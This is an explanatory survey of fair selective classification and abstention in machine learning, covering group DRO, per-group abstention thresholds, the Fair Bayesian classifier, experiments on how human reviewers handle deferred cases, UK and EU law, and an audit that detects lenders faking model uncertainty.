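Ordinary training minimises the average penalty for wrong answers over all the records, so a model can do badly on a small group at little cost. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the average penalty in the worst-served group instead:

L(θ) = max over groups g of the average of ℓ(θ; x, y) within g,

where θ stands for the model's weights and ℓ is the penalty on one record. Suppose a group of 900 people has an average penalty of 0.2 and a group of 100 has 0.8. A change to the weights that moved these figures to 0.15 and 0.9 would lower the overall average from 0.26 to 0.225, so ordinary training would favour it. Group DRO would not, because the worst group's penalty rises.

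Jones and colleagues tried group DRO because their theory linked the widening gaps to unequal accuracy at full coverage. The method made full-coverage accuracy much more similar across groups on their five datasets. Abstaining then raised the worst group's accuracy on all five, at about the same rate as their benchmark that ignores groups. Small gaps remained for the bird photographs and the X-rays. The groups' margins also became more alike, which equal accuracy alone would not guarantee.

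Group DRO requires a group label for every training record, though not for new cases. On CelebA, for example, the developer had to know which training photos showed blond men. A lender that doesn't record applicants' race could not use the method to protect racial groups.

The result also depends on the measure of performance. In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021) compared groups by precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. On the X-rays, group DRO widened the precision gap. They designed their own method to achieve sufficiency, which means that, given the features the model extracts from a record, the person's group adds no information about the outcome.

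If a model has this property, a developer can calibrate its scores within every group. Raising the confidence threshold then removes the predictions most likely to be wrong in each group, so it never lowers any group's selective accuracy or precision.

The researchers push a model towards sufficiency by fitting a separate predictor for each group on the shared features. For each person, they compare how well the predictor for that person's group and the predictor for a randomly drawn group fit the outcome. They multiply the difference by 0.7 and add it as a penalty in training. If the features contain everything relevant about group membership, the predictors are the same and the penalty is zero.

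The table shows average accuracy over all levels of coverage, followed by the average precision gap between the two groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (altered) | 0.931, gap 0.220 | 0.911, gap 0.116 | 0.887, gap 0.021 |
| CelebA | 0.852, gap 0.094 | 0.965, gap 0.018 | 0.975, gap 0.013 |
| Civil Comments | 0.888, gap 0.026 | 0.944, gap 0.013 | 0.943, gap 0.010 |
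| CheXpert-device | 0.929, gap 0.064 | 0.933, gap 0.080 | 0.934, gap 0.031 |

Sufficiency gave the smallest gap on every dataset, but it lowered accuracy on Adult by more than four points. The researchers had made that dataset artificially difficult by deleting all but 50 of the high earners of one sex.

Perfect calibration within each group does not guarantee equal precision. Suppose everyone who receives a positive prediction in one group has a score of 0.95, while in another group half have 0.95 and half have 0.75. Because the scores are calibrated, precision is 95% in the first group and 85% in the second. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* makes this point about thresholds in general and finds that it holds even when the scores are the true probabilities.

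### Setting each group's abstention rate

Retraining may be too expensive, or a supplier may not allow it. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, adjust the output of an existing classifier instead. The developer chooses a coverage c_s for each group s, and the method looks for the rule that solves this problem:

- minimise the selective error
- keep the coverage of each group s equal to c_s
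- give each group the same share of positive labels among its predicted cases.

The last condition is a version of demographic parity, the requirement that a classifier label people positive at the same rate in every group.

They prove that the best rule gives each group its own decision threshold and abstains in a band around it. For instance, group A might have a threshold of 0.55 and a band from 0.50 to 0.60, and group B a threshold of 0.40 and a band from 0.30 to 0.50. A person with a score of 0.52 would get no prediction in group A and a positive label in group B. The system therefore has to know each new person's group, and the law may forbid it to use that information.

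The procedure has four steps:

1. Take any classifier that produces scores.
2. Collect new records that include group membership. They need not include outcomes.
3. Add a tiny random number to each score to break ties.
4. Solve a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, to find the threshold and band for each group.

The tie-breaking matters for random forests, which give many people identical scores. Without it, the method missed some of its coverage targets on Adult.

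Because coverage and positive rates don't depend on the true outcomes, the method can control them no matter how inaccurate the original classifier is. With two groups and 10,000 unlabelled records from each, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that each group's coverage is within about 2.4 percentage points of its target. The limit on positive rates is much looser. At 90% coverage, it allows a group's rate to differ from the overall rate by about 30 points, and reducing that difference to three points would take about a million records per group.

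In practice, the method came much closer to its targets than these limits require. Schreuder and Chzhen tested it on Adult and German Credit, comparing women and men and giving both the same coverage, from 80% to 99%. On Adult, moderately low abstention rates were enough to match or exceed the original classifier's accuracy while satisfying demographic parity. On German Credit, they report that an abstention rate of 1% was enough. But that test set had only 200 people, so a 1% rate leaves out two people, which can change accuracy by only about one percentage point. The result must therefore come mostly from the new thresholds.

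A developer could apply this method to disagreement by using the share of models that vote for the positive label as the score. The guarantees on coverage and positive rates would still hold, since they apply to any score. However, the rule might no longer have the lowest possible error, and people in a group with a threshold of 0.40 could get positive labels even when most of the models predict the negative one. Random tie-breaking would also decide who got a prediction among people with the same vote share.

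### Protecting each group's accuracy

Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, add a "no harm" condition: for each group, the error rate on the cases the classifier still predicts may not exceed the original classifier's error rate on all cases, unless the developer allows some slack. The developer also sets a maximum abstention rate for each group and a maximum gap between groups, such as five points in positive rates.

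The method can reverse predictions as well as withhold them. In one example, the original classifier accepts 30% of one group and 70% of another, and the permitted gap is ten points. Abstaining on 10% of the second group lowers its acceptance rate only to 60%, so the system must also change another 20% of that group from accept to reject to bring the rate down to 40%.

A program first uses the true outcomes to choose which training predictions to abstain on or reverse. Because the outcomes of new cases are unknown, two neural networks then learn to predict these decisions from people's features and the original classifier's scores. Many sets of decisions are usually equally good, so among people with the same group, outcome and original prediction, the method abstains on those whose predictions have the lowest confidence.

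Yin and colleagues prove exactly when the program can satisfy demographic parity. Suppose the true rate of positive outcomes is 30 points higher in one group, and the original classifier is wrong about 10% of each group. If the permitted gap is five points and there is no slack, the system must be allowed to abstain on at least 5.6% of the group with the higher rate. If the permitted gap is ten points, it does not need to abstain.

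A more accurate classifier would need more abstentions. If its error were 5% in each group, the minimum abstention rate for a five-point gap in positive rates would rise from 5.6% to 15.8%. A classifier can make the groups' positive rates more equal than their true rates only by making mistakes or abstaining, and the no-harm condition allows fewer mistakes when the original classifier is more accurate.

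The program can always satisfy limits on gaps in true and false positive rates, even without abstaining, because it is given the true outcomes and can reverse every wrong prediction. The networks that handle new cases don't have those outcomes, so they may not meet the limits.

The reported accuracy figures also make imitating the program look easier than it is. With a maximum abstention rate of 10%, the abstention network matched 90% to 96% of the program's decisions on the training data, but a network that never abstained would match at least 90%. The guarantees apply only to the program's decisions, and accuracy fell slightly for some groups in the tests. Still, on Adult, COMPAS and a dataset of law students, the method generally reduced gaps more than two earlier methods did and lost less accuracy.

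Yin and colleagues measure a group's positive rate over everyone in the group, while Schreuder and Chzhen count only the people who receive a prediction. If a classifier approves 30 people out of 100 and abstains on ten it would have refused, the positive rate is 30% by the first measure and 33% by the second. Yin and colleagues argue that withholding refusals should not make a group appear better off. But if the classifier instead abstains on ten of the 30 people it would have approved, the first measure falls to 20%, even if reviewers later approve all ten. An auditor can avoid both problems by measuring positive rates after review.

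Another approach is to abstain on predictions that look discriminatory. Lenders et al. (2024), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, reject uncertain predictions and use rule-based checks and situation testing, which compares how a system treats similar people from different groups. They report smaller gaps between groups in error rates and positive rates among the predicted cases. Reviewers can also see why a prediction was flagged as possibly unfair, which they could not learn from a low confidence score.

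### The cost of equal abstention rates

If a system abstains more often for one group than another, a natural correction is to equalize the abstention rates. In the group whose predictions are less stable, this can force the system to classify people it would otherwise have sent to review.

Take the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, and sort each group by how strongly the models agree.

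| Agreement | Group A: people | Group A: mistakes | Group B: people | Group B: mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 35 | 700 | 70 |
| Moderate | 100 | 10 | 100 | 30 |
| Low | 100 | 35 | 200 | 80 |

Suppose a common threshold falls within the moderate band. Votes in that band are slightly less divided in group A than in group B, so the system predicts for everyone in the band in group A and abstains on everyone in it in group B. The abstention rates are the same as before, 10% in group A and 30% in group B. The next table compares this rule with equal abstention rates, assuming that reviewers are wrong on 20% of abstained cases in both groups.

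| | Common threshold | Both rates 20% | Both rates 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective error, group A | 5.0% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Selective error, group B | 10.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| Error after review, group A | 6.5% | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| Error after review, group B | 13.0% | 14.0% | 13.0% |
| Total reviews | 400 | 400 | 600 |

Setting both rates at 20% requires the same number of reviews as the common threshold but leaves more errors across the two groups combined. It moves 100 cases in group A from the classifier to reviewers, although the classifier was wrong on only 10% of them, and 100 cases in group B from reviewers to the classifier, which is wrong on 30% of them. The gap in selective error grows from 5.0 points to 8.1.

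Setting both rates at 30% avoids the extra mistakes in group B but adds 200 reviews, all of people in group A. The classifier would have labelled about 186 of those people correctly.

Requiring equal selective error would widen the gap in abstention rates. Even if the system predicted for everyone in group A, its error there would be 8%, still below group B's 10%. To equalize the errors, the system would have to abstain on even more people in group B.

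Yin and colleagues also find that requiring similar abstention rates for people with the same outcome in different groups raises the lowest error their program can achieve. A developer might still accept the higher error if being sent to review is itself a serious burden, for instance because it means weeks without a decision.

### Abstaining when the data rule out both labels

O'Neill and Costello use a test of the recorded outcomes instead of confidence or disagreement. Their Fair Bayesian classifier sorts people into cells whose members have identical records, and gives everyone in a cell the same label or no label.

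For a cell of N people, T of whom have the outcome, the method starts by treating every underlying rate as equally plausible. Updating on the data gives a Beta(T + 1, N − T + 1) distribution for the rate, which is centred near T/N and narrows as N grows. The method uses this distribution to predict how many people would have the outcome in a new sample of N people from the same cell. It rules out the positive label if it is too unlikely that all of them would, and the negative label if it is too unlikely that none would.

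On Adult, "too unlikely" means a chance of less than about one in 20 million. The table applies that limit to four cells.

| People in the cell | People with the outcome | Labels the data allow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | Both | Broader subgroups decide |
| 100 | 90 | Positive only | Positive |
| 100 | 51 | Neither | Abstain |
| 1,000 | 900 | Neither | Abstain |

The method abstains on the cell of 1,000 people even though a positive label would be right for 900 of them. With that much data, a new sample would almost certainly include at least one person without the outcome. O'Neill and Costello acknowledge that their test can rule out an accurate label for this reason. More data can therefore lead to more abstentions, even when the observed rate stays the same.

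For small cells, the method uses evidence from broader subgroups, each defined by only some of the features. The number of people the classifier labels positive in each subgroup must fall within a plausible range. One subgroup in the Adult dataset contains 103 non-white married women in office jobs, 34 of whom have high incomes, and its range is 2 to 67. A decision tree and a neural network labelled none of them as high earners. The Fair Bayesian classifier labelled ten as high earners, which satisfies the constraint but is far below 34.

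An optimisation program searches for labels that satisfy all these constraints. O'Neill and Costello choose the strictest limit on "too unlikely" that still allows a solution, so the choice doesn't depend on accuracy.

The approach covers many more overlapping groups than earlier work. A method called multicalibration repeatedly finds the subgroup whose predicted probabilities are least accurate and corrects them, but the number of possible subgroups grows exponentially with the number of features. O'Neill and Costello note that experiments with one leading version covered only about 14 to 28 combinations of race, gender and insurance type. Their method generated 81,380 subgroups on Adult and 142,030 on Bank Marketing, a dataset about whether customers take up a bank's product. The larger problem took less than two minutes on an ordinary laptop.

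They compared their classifier with a decision tree, a neural network and a logistic regression adjusted by multicalibration. All the accuracy figures below cover only the people for whom the Fair Bayesian classifier makes a prediction.

| Dataset | Abstention rate | Fair Bayesian | Decision tree | Neural network | Multicalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 50.4% | 94.2% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 92.6% |
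| COMPAS | 9.6% | 77.6% | 67.4% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| Bank Marketing | 11.3% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 91.5% | 69.1% |

On the Adult dataset, the method abstained on half the people and was 94.2% accurate on the rest. An ordinary decision tree was nearly as accurate on those same people. The abstentions came from only 63 cells, which held about 360 people each on average.

The ten-point advantage on COMPAS may not carry over to new defendants. The Fair Bayesian classifier used the outcomes of everyone it was scored on, while the other models trained on 80% of the records. The 5,388 defendants fell into 1,485 cells, an average of fewer than four per cell. When a defendant has a unique record, the method favours that person's outcome unless the constraints on broader subgroups prevent it. This raises accuracy on the recorded data but doesn't show that the method can predict outcomes it hasn't seen. O'Neill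 and Costello argue that the constraints protect it from overfitting, but they leave a test on held-out data to future work.

The method also does not remove instability. It labels small, evenly split cells, where bootstrapped models would disagree and a new sample of records could change the label. It abstains on large cells with a narrow majority, where nearly all the models would agree. It therefore abstains mainly because of noise in well-documented groups, not because of variance.

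This also changes which groups are likely to have more abstentions. On Adult, 75% of white people belong to cells of at least 100, compared with 25% of non-white people. Since only large cells can rule out both labels, white people probably get more of the abstentions. Non-white people are more likely to get a prediction, but it will more often be based on evidence from broader subgroups.

### Fairness corrections that increase disagreement

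Correcting a gap between groups can make individual predictions less stable. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, give the example of a classifier that labels people positive if one measurement exceeds a cut-off. One cut-off is more accurate than all others, but its average gap between groups in true and false positive rates is 0.15. Requiring a gap of at most 0.10 rules it out and leaves two others that are as accurate as each other. For anyone whose measurement lies between these two, the label depends on which one the developer chooses.

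They then tested standard fairness corrections on real data. They trained ten models with different random seeds, corrected each one, and measured how much each person's scores varied. On data about US high-school students, the uncorrected random forests mostly agreed. After one of the corrections, predictions remained consistent for about half the students but were close to a coin toss for 20%.

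In a sample of 50,000 Brazilian students who had taken a college entrance exam, the corrections reduced the average gap between groups from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy only from 67% to 66%. Two of the corrections made scores more stable for half the students but much less stable for the other half, which can't be seen from accuracy and the gap alone.

The size of the effect depends on the correction. One correction produced models that agreed on 90% of the students. Tightening or loosening a correction made little difference, so a developer cannot rely on a milder version of the same correction to limit the instability.

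Long and colleagues recommend averaging the scores of several corrected models. With 30 models in each average, the least stable scores on the Brazilian data varied no more than those of single uncorrected models. On the US data, 17 models were enough. Their theorem guarantees with 95% probability that two such averages differ by less than 0.1 for a given person, but only with nearly 900 models. The gaps between groups stayed small after averaging, although the researchers could not prove that this would always happen.

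If a developer measures self-consistency before correcting the models, the abstention rule will miss people whose predictions the correction made unstable. Each retraining run should therefore repeat the whole process, including any group thresholds or abstention networks, before the developer counts the models' votes.

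## Deciding what happens to people the model declines to judge

When a system abstains on a loan application, someone still has to approve or refuse the loan, and doing nothing has the same effect as refusing it. The value of an abstention therefore depends on what the organisation does next.

### Five ways to handle an abstained case

An organisation can ask a human reviewer to decide, either without seeing a prediction or with one marked as uncertain. It can also ask for more information, apply a default outcome, or postpone the decision. The table shows who bears the main burden of each option.

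| Option | Loan | Bail or sentencing | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided review | The applicant waits and depends on one officer's judgment | The defendant depends on which judge hears the case | The patient depends on one clinician, who has less time for others |
| Review with a flagged prediction | The applicant, if the officer follows a wrong prediction or overrides a right one | The defendant or a future victim, for the same reason | The patient, for the same reason |
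| More information | The applicant has to find documents, and some give up | The defendant may stay in custody while someone prepares a report | The patient has further tests, with their risks and expense |
| Default outcome | Refusal harms people who would have repaid, and approval costs the lender | Detention harms people who would not have reoffended, and release exposes possible victims | No treatment harms the sick, and treatment exposes healthy people to side effects |
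| Delay | The applicant may lose the purchase | The defendant may stay in custody | The disease may progress |

A default decision is cheap for the organisation, but it has the same effect as a prediction. A lender that refuses every abstained applicant treats them all as if the model had predicted they would not repay. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* that abstaining on a loan often amounts to denying it. If several lenders buy the same system and use the same default decision, they could all refuse the same applicant.

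Asking for more information works only if the new information helps to predict the outcome. A recent payslip, for example, might distinguish two borrowers with identical credit records. Delaying a decision likewise works only if it provides new evidence, such as a repeat scan after a month that can show whether a shadow has grown.

Meyer and colleagues asked 358 US adults what should happen when two equally good models disagree. Each person considered one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours or selecting people for tax audits, and chose eight times between two randomly selected solutions. They preferred to let a human expert decide. Choosing at random was the least popular solution, although some philosophers recommend it. Respondents also strongly opposed simply using one of the models. Learning about the disagreement did not measurably change their overall rating of the system's fairness.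 The survey doesn't show whether human reviewers decide well.

### How well human reviewers decide

Review reduces errors only if reviewers are wrong less often than the classifier on the cases it abstains from. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges with an algorithm whose recommendations they could override. According to the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, the judges worked in one US city between October 2016 and March 2020 and saw a risk score and a release recommendation for each defendant.

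When the judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Sargeant and colleagues cite these results as evidence about lenders, but the study covered only bail judges.

The results don't show how judges would perform on abstained cases, because the judges chose when to override the algorithm, perhaps often when it was confident and right. The classifier is usually much less accurate on abstained cases, so a reviewer can outperform it more easily. The study suggests that reviewers differ greatly in skill, and that an organisation should measure each reviewer's results where it can.

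Other evidence is more favourable to human judgment. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, describe a study of child-welfare workers in Allegheny County who decided which reported cases to investigate. The algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which Black and white children were investigated, and the workers' judgment narrowed it to 9%.

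A recommendation can also change a decision without adding information. Albright (2023) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases, and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that this happened even when the risk predictions did not change. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for a mistake. If so, a judge who learns only that the model abstained loses that protection and may detain more people. But lenient recommendations also widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, so restoring them might not be fairer.

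Lee and colleagues tested whether unstable predictions affect experts' decisions. They worked with a selective US university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 admissions cycle. They trained two models in the same way, one on a single year of past applications and the other on two years. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and the researchers randomly chose which score the admissions officers saw.

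The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Showing the officers the higher score raised these applicants' chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The officers had good reason to give the score little weight, because they also read essays and recommendation letters and the university did not use the score as a cut-off.

However, the experiment can't rule out an effect that would matter to applicants. The standard error of 0.33 percentage points gives a 95% range from about −0.2 to 1.1 points. Only about 4% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so an effect at the top of the range would be a relative increase of more than a quarter. The experiment also doesn't show that the officers made good decisions, since admissions have no agreed right answer to compare them with.

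### Telling reviewers that the model abstained

Simulations of deferral usually assume that people judge a case the model declines as they would if no model existed. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They asked 198 people whether each of 80 pictures contained an animal. The model had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its hidden prediction was right for half. Each person saw four different messages, each shown with 20 of the pictures.

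| What the person saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message about the model | 58.4% |
| "Model deferred" | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| "Model deferred" and the prediction | about 59% |

The third and last figures follow from averages that Bondi and colleagues report. Telling people that the model had deferred helped, perhaps because they expected a hard picture and looked more carefully. Also showing them the prediction cancelled most of this benefit.

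Compared with no message, seeing only the prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 points when the model was wrong and raised it by 5.1 points when the model was right. If these effects stayed the same whatever share of the pictures the model got right, showing the prediction would help only if the model was right on more than about 63% of the deferred cases. It was right on about 58% of all the pictures on which it actually deferred. In Cooper and colleagues' Adult experiment, the majority vote was right on just over 60% of the abstained cases, but people judging income records might respond differently to a prediction. Bondi and colleagues do not expect the pattern to hold across all datasets and levels of expertise.

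*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* reports an experiment that found a harmful response to deferral. The researchers recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states and gave each nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, they were randomly assigned to see either all the model's predictions or a version that withheld some and displayed the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions for which the second version would withhold the prediction.

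| | Treatment accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment. The rise in false negatives was statistically significant, but the fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though all of them had confirmed beforehand that a deferral was not an opinion. Or they may have concentrated on the conditions for which they saw a prediction.

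The false negative rate rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support tools, but by only 2 points among those who had. Training might therefore help. However, the clinicians who had used the tools were also older and more likely to be doctors, and the study was too small to test the difference formally.

These results are weaker evidence about flagged predictions than they seem. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong. A real abstention rule cannot identify mistakes so precisely, so the predictions it withheld would mislead clinicians less often. Clinicians also always reviewed the cases without AI first, so fatigue or practice may explain part of the difference.

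An operator's reviewers may not behave like those in either experiment, so the operator can randomly vary the message on a sample of abstained cases and compare both kinds of error. For a diagnosis, it could also require reviewers to answer explicitly about each condition on which the model deferred.

### Uncertainty thresholds under UK equality law

Sargeant and colleagues analyse two designs in which a person makes every decision. The first hides any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the second shows it with a yellow warning flag. The researchers measure uncertainty with one model's probabilities, but most of their reasoning would also apply to a threshold based on disagreement between models.

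The Equality Act 2010 prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. With narrow exceptions, an organisation cannot justify direct discrimination by giving a good reason for it. Sargeant and colleagues think an uncertainty threshold is unlikely to count as direct discrimination. Courts have generally required an "exact correspondence" between a neutral-looking criterion and the characteristic, such as that between pregnancy and being female. Uncertainty corresponds much less closely to race or sex, because a prediction can also be uncertain due to missing data, conflicting features or a poorly fitting model. The question remains open, since other legal scholars argue that some algorithms can discriminate directly through proxies.

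Indirect discrimination is more likely. A claimant would have to show that the organisation applies the same rule to everyone and that the rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The threshold is such a rule because, in the lending example described earlier, it applies to every applicant but sends more of those from historically excluded groups to manual review. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this difference in procedure is itself a disadvantage, even before anyone considers who gets a loan.

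The organisation can then try to justify the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Reducing wrongful refusals would be a legitimate aim, but the organisation would also need to show two things:

- **The rule serves the aim.** Sending uncertain cases to unaided reviewers must actually reduce errors. Evidence that the classifier performs badly on those cases is not enough if the reviewers are no better.
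- **The rule is reasonably necessary.** The organisation has to consider less discriminatory alternatives, such as recalibrating the model, setting thresholds by group, or showing flagged predictions.

Group thresholds also carry a legal risk. A lender that applies a different threshold to women treats them differently because of their sex. If that treatment is less favourable, it could be direct discrimination, and the lender's good intentions would not be a defence.

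Public bodies also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In the *Bridges* case (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove bias. A police force buying a reoffending tool should therefore ask the supplier how well the tool is calibrated within each group before signing the contract, and keep checking afterwards. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

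### The case for showing a flagged prediction

Sargeant and colleagues prefer flagging uncertain predictions to hiding them, on legal grounds. With flagging, everyone goes through the same process, and reviewers keep information that might help them. An uncertain prediction that is right 60% of the time is better than a coin toss. Flagging also places less of a burden on the people affected, so an organisation should find it easier to justify.

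Sargeant and colleagues worry mainly about biased overrides. Suppose a model tentatively predicts that an applicant will repay, but the loan officer sees the flag and refuses the loan. The officer may have information the model lacks, or may use the flag as a reason to act on a prejudice. If officers override favourable predictions more often for one group, the flag harms people in that group whom the model would have approved. They also doubt that the opposite override, approving someone the model tentatively rejected, reliably helps under-represented groups.

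Reviewers may also ignore the warning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS scores in sentencing if five written warnings accompanied them. Critics argued that many judges lack the means to evaluate such a tool and will still anchor on the score. Warnings will probably lose whatever effect they have if they appear on a large share of cases.

The wildlife experiment is evidence against the legal preference, since people were less accurate when they saw a flagged prediction than when they saw only the flag. Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on decisions is uncertain. The legal argument partly depends on this effect, because an alternative that produces more errors may not achieve the organisation's aim as well. As a compromise, reviewers could record a provisional decision before they see the prediction. This would show how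 often the prediction changed their minds and for whom, but neither experiment tested this approach.

### Human review and data protection

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the UK's restrictions on decisions made solely by machines. Organisations may now make most such decisions if they tell people about the significant ones and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on special categories of personal data, such as health records.

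The safeguards apply only if a decision lacks "meaningful human involvement", so organisations have an incentive to add a reviewer, even one who merely approves what the model predicts. Sargeant and colleagues warn that flagging predictions could help organisations avoid the safeguards, because the reviewer appears to be exercising judgment. Hiding uncertain predictions doesn't solve the problem, because reviewers may still automatically approve the rest.

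When a system decides predicted cases by itself and sends abstained cases to human reviewers, the people with predictions get the statutory safeguards. Those whose cases were too uncertain for the model may not, because a person decided them. An organisation can avoid this difference by offering everyone the same rights.

### A proposal under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems, from deployers, who use them. If a bank buys a credit model, only the provider can easily retrain it, but only the bank knows who has applied for a loan. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* proposes that providers of high-risk systems give deployers a tool for checking how much equally good models disagree about each person.

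The provider could store a modest number of alternative models, trained on different samples and with different settings, and run them on each new case. The tool would then report a conflict ratio, the share of models that vote for the less popular label. The ratio is 0 for a unanimous vote, 0.14 for an 87–14 vote and 0.5 for an even split. The paper recommends that deployers involve a person when the ratio is high, though it notes that their current duties don't require this.

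Its legal argument rests on two provisions, which require providers to document a system's accuracy for "specific persons" and, when appropriate, to tell deployers about its performance for them. But both cover "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could argue that results for each group are enough. Technical standards may settle what providers have to report. The paper predates the outcome of the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to amend the Act, so the dates it gives for the high-risk rules may no longer hold.

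Deployers would also need to know which models the provider counted as equally good. In the paper's experiment on US employment data, every model whose accuracy was within 10 percentage points of the best one's counted. The best model was about 78% accurate, so one with 68% accuracy would qualify. An applicant could reasonably object to a delay caused by models that the provider would never have sold.

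### False claims of uncertainty

A lender can avoid a group of people by falsely claiming that its model is uncertain about them, then demanding so many documents that they give up. Its records will show few refusals. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Confidential Guardian* that a lender could train a model to appear uncertain about a chosen group without making the model less accurate.

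Their method, called Mirage, trains the model normally on most people. For the targeted group, it lowers the probability of the correct label to just above that of the others. With two labels, the target is (1 + ε)/2, where the lender chooses a small ε. If ε is 0.1, the model learns to give the correct label a probability of 0.55. It still tends to predict the right label, but any rule that requires 70% confidence will withhold the prediction.

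Using a credit dataset, Rabanser and colleagues manipulated a model to target people under 35 with credit scores below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's accuracy for this group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% afterwards, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would not detect it.

A calibration check exposes the manipulation, because a model with 60% confidence in its predictions for a group should not be right 94% of the time. Under the proposed audit, the auditor supplies records with known outcomes, sorts the model's predictions into confidence bands, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each band. The lender uses a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran the calculation correctly without revealing the model. In the targeted band, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 11 points on the credit data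 and 9 points on Adult.

The audit has several limits:

- The auditor's records must include enough people from the targeted group. The fewer there are, the harder the manipulation is to detect.
- Poor calibration can be an honest mistake, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate, not proof of misconduct.
- Large models are expensive to check. At the reported speeds, 10,000 Adult records would take about two hours, but 10,000 face photographs would take more than five weeks.

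An auditor who knows or suspects which group is affected should also measure the model's calibration for that group separately. On Adult, the model was right about 76% of the time for the targeted group, while training pushed its confidence towards 55%, a difference of about 21 points. The gap for the whole band was less than half that, probably because the band also contained people the model was truly uncertain about.

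This audit tests stated probabilities, so it may miss a lender that manipulates votes, for example by adding models trained to disagree about one group. The independent retraining described earlier checks for this more directly. Neither method would catch a lender that doesn't manipulate its model but whose reviewers make unreasonable demands of the people referred to them.

### What to record and what to tell the person

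Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered an intervention, and whether and why the reviewer agreed with the prediction. They think that requiring reasons is probably the best protection against automatic approval, although researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. For a system based on votes, a useful log would contain:

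- the vote count, the threshold and the version of the ensemble
- the majority label, even if the reviewer did not see it
- what the reviewer saw, what they decided and why
- any further information the organisation requested, and the dates of the abstention and the final decision
- the true outcome, if anyone learns it.

Keeping the majority label lets an auditor check whether review improved on the classifier. If the organisation shows reviewers the flagged predictions, the auditor can also compare how often they override favourable ones in each group. The auditor can use dates and document requests to check whether the review process wears some applicants down. Comparing groups requires data on group membership, which the organisation can store separately so reviewers don't see it.

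The person should receive a notice explaining that the system made no prediction, who will decide instead and by when, what information might help, and how to challenge the decision. A lender might write: "Our automated system could not reach a reliable result on your application. A loan officer will decide by 14 March. You may send recent payslips, but you don't have to." If the officer then refuses the loan, the officer needs reasons that would justify the refusal without citing the model's uncertainty. "The model was uncertain" is not an adequate explanation because it describes the model, not the applicant.

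Organisations may hesitate to disclose the vote because it can give applicants a concrete reason to appeal. An applicant who was refused a loan could point out that 61 of 101 models would have approved it, but would have almost nothing to contest if told only that the case "needed further review". The EU proposal would disclose the vote to the deployer, but applicants will not know that the models disagreed unless the deployer tells them.

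## Choosing between abstention and other remedies for instability

An organisation that finds unstable predictions can abstain on them, try to make the models agree, settle their disagreements by a vote or a lottery, or keep using one model. The choice depends partly on what is wrong with an unstable prediction, which is disputed.

### Does an arbitrary prediction wrong anyone?

Black, Raghavan and Barocas argue in *Model Multiplicity* (2022) that disagreement among equally good models removes the usual justification for a decision. A lender might justify refusing an applicant by saying that it used the most accurate model available, but this does not explain the refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the applicant.

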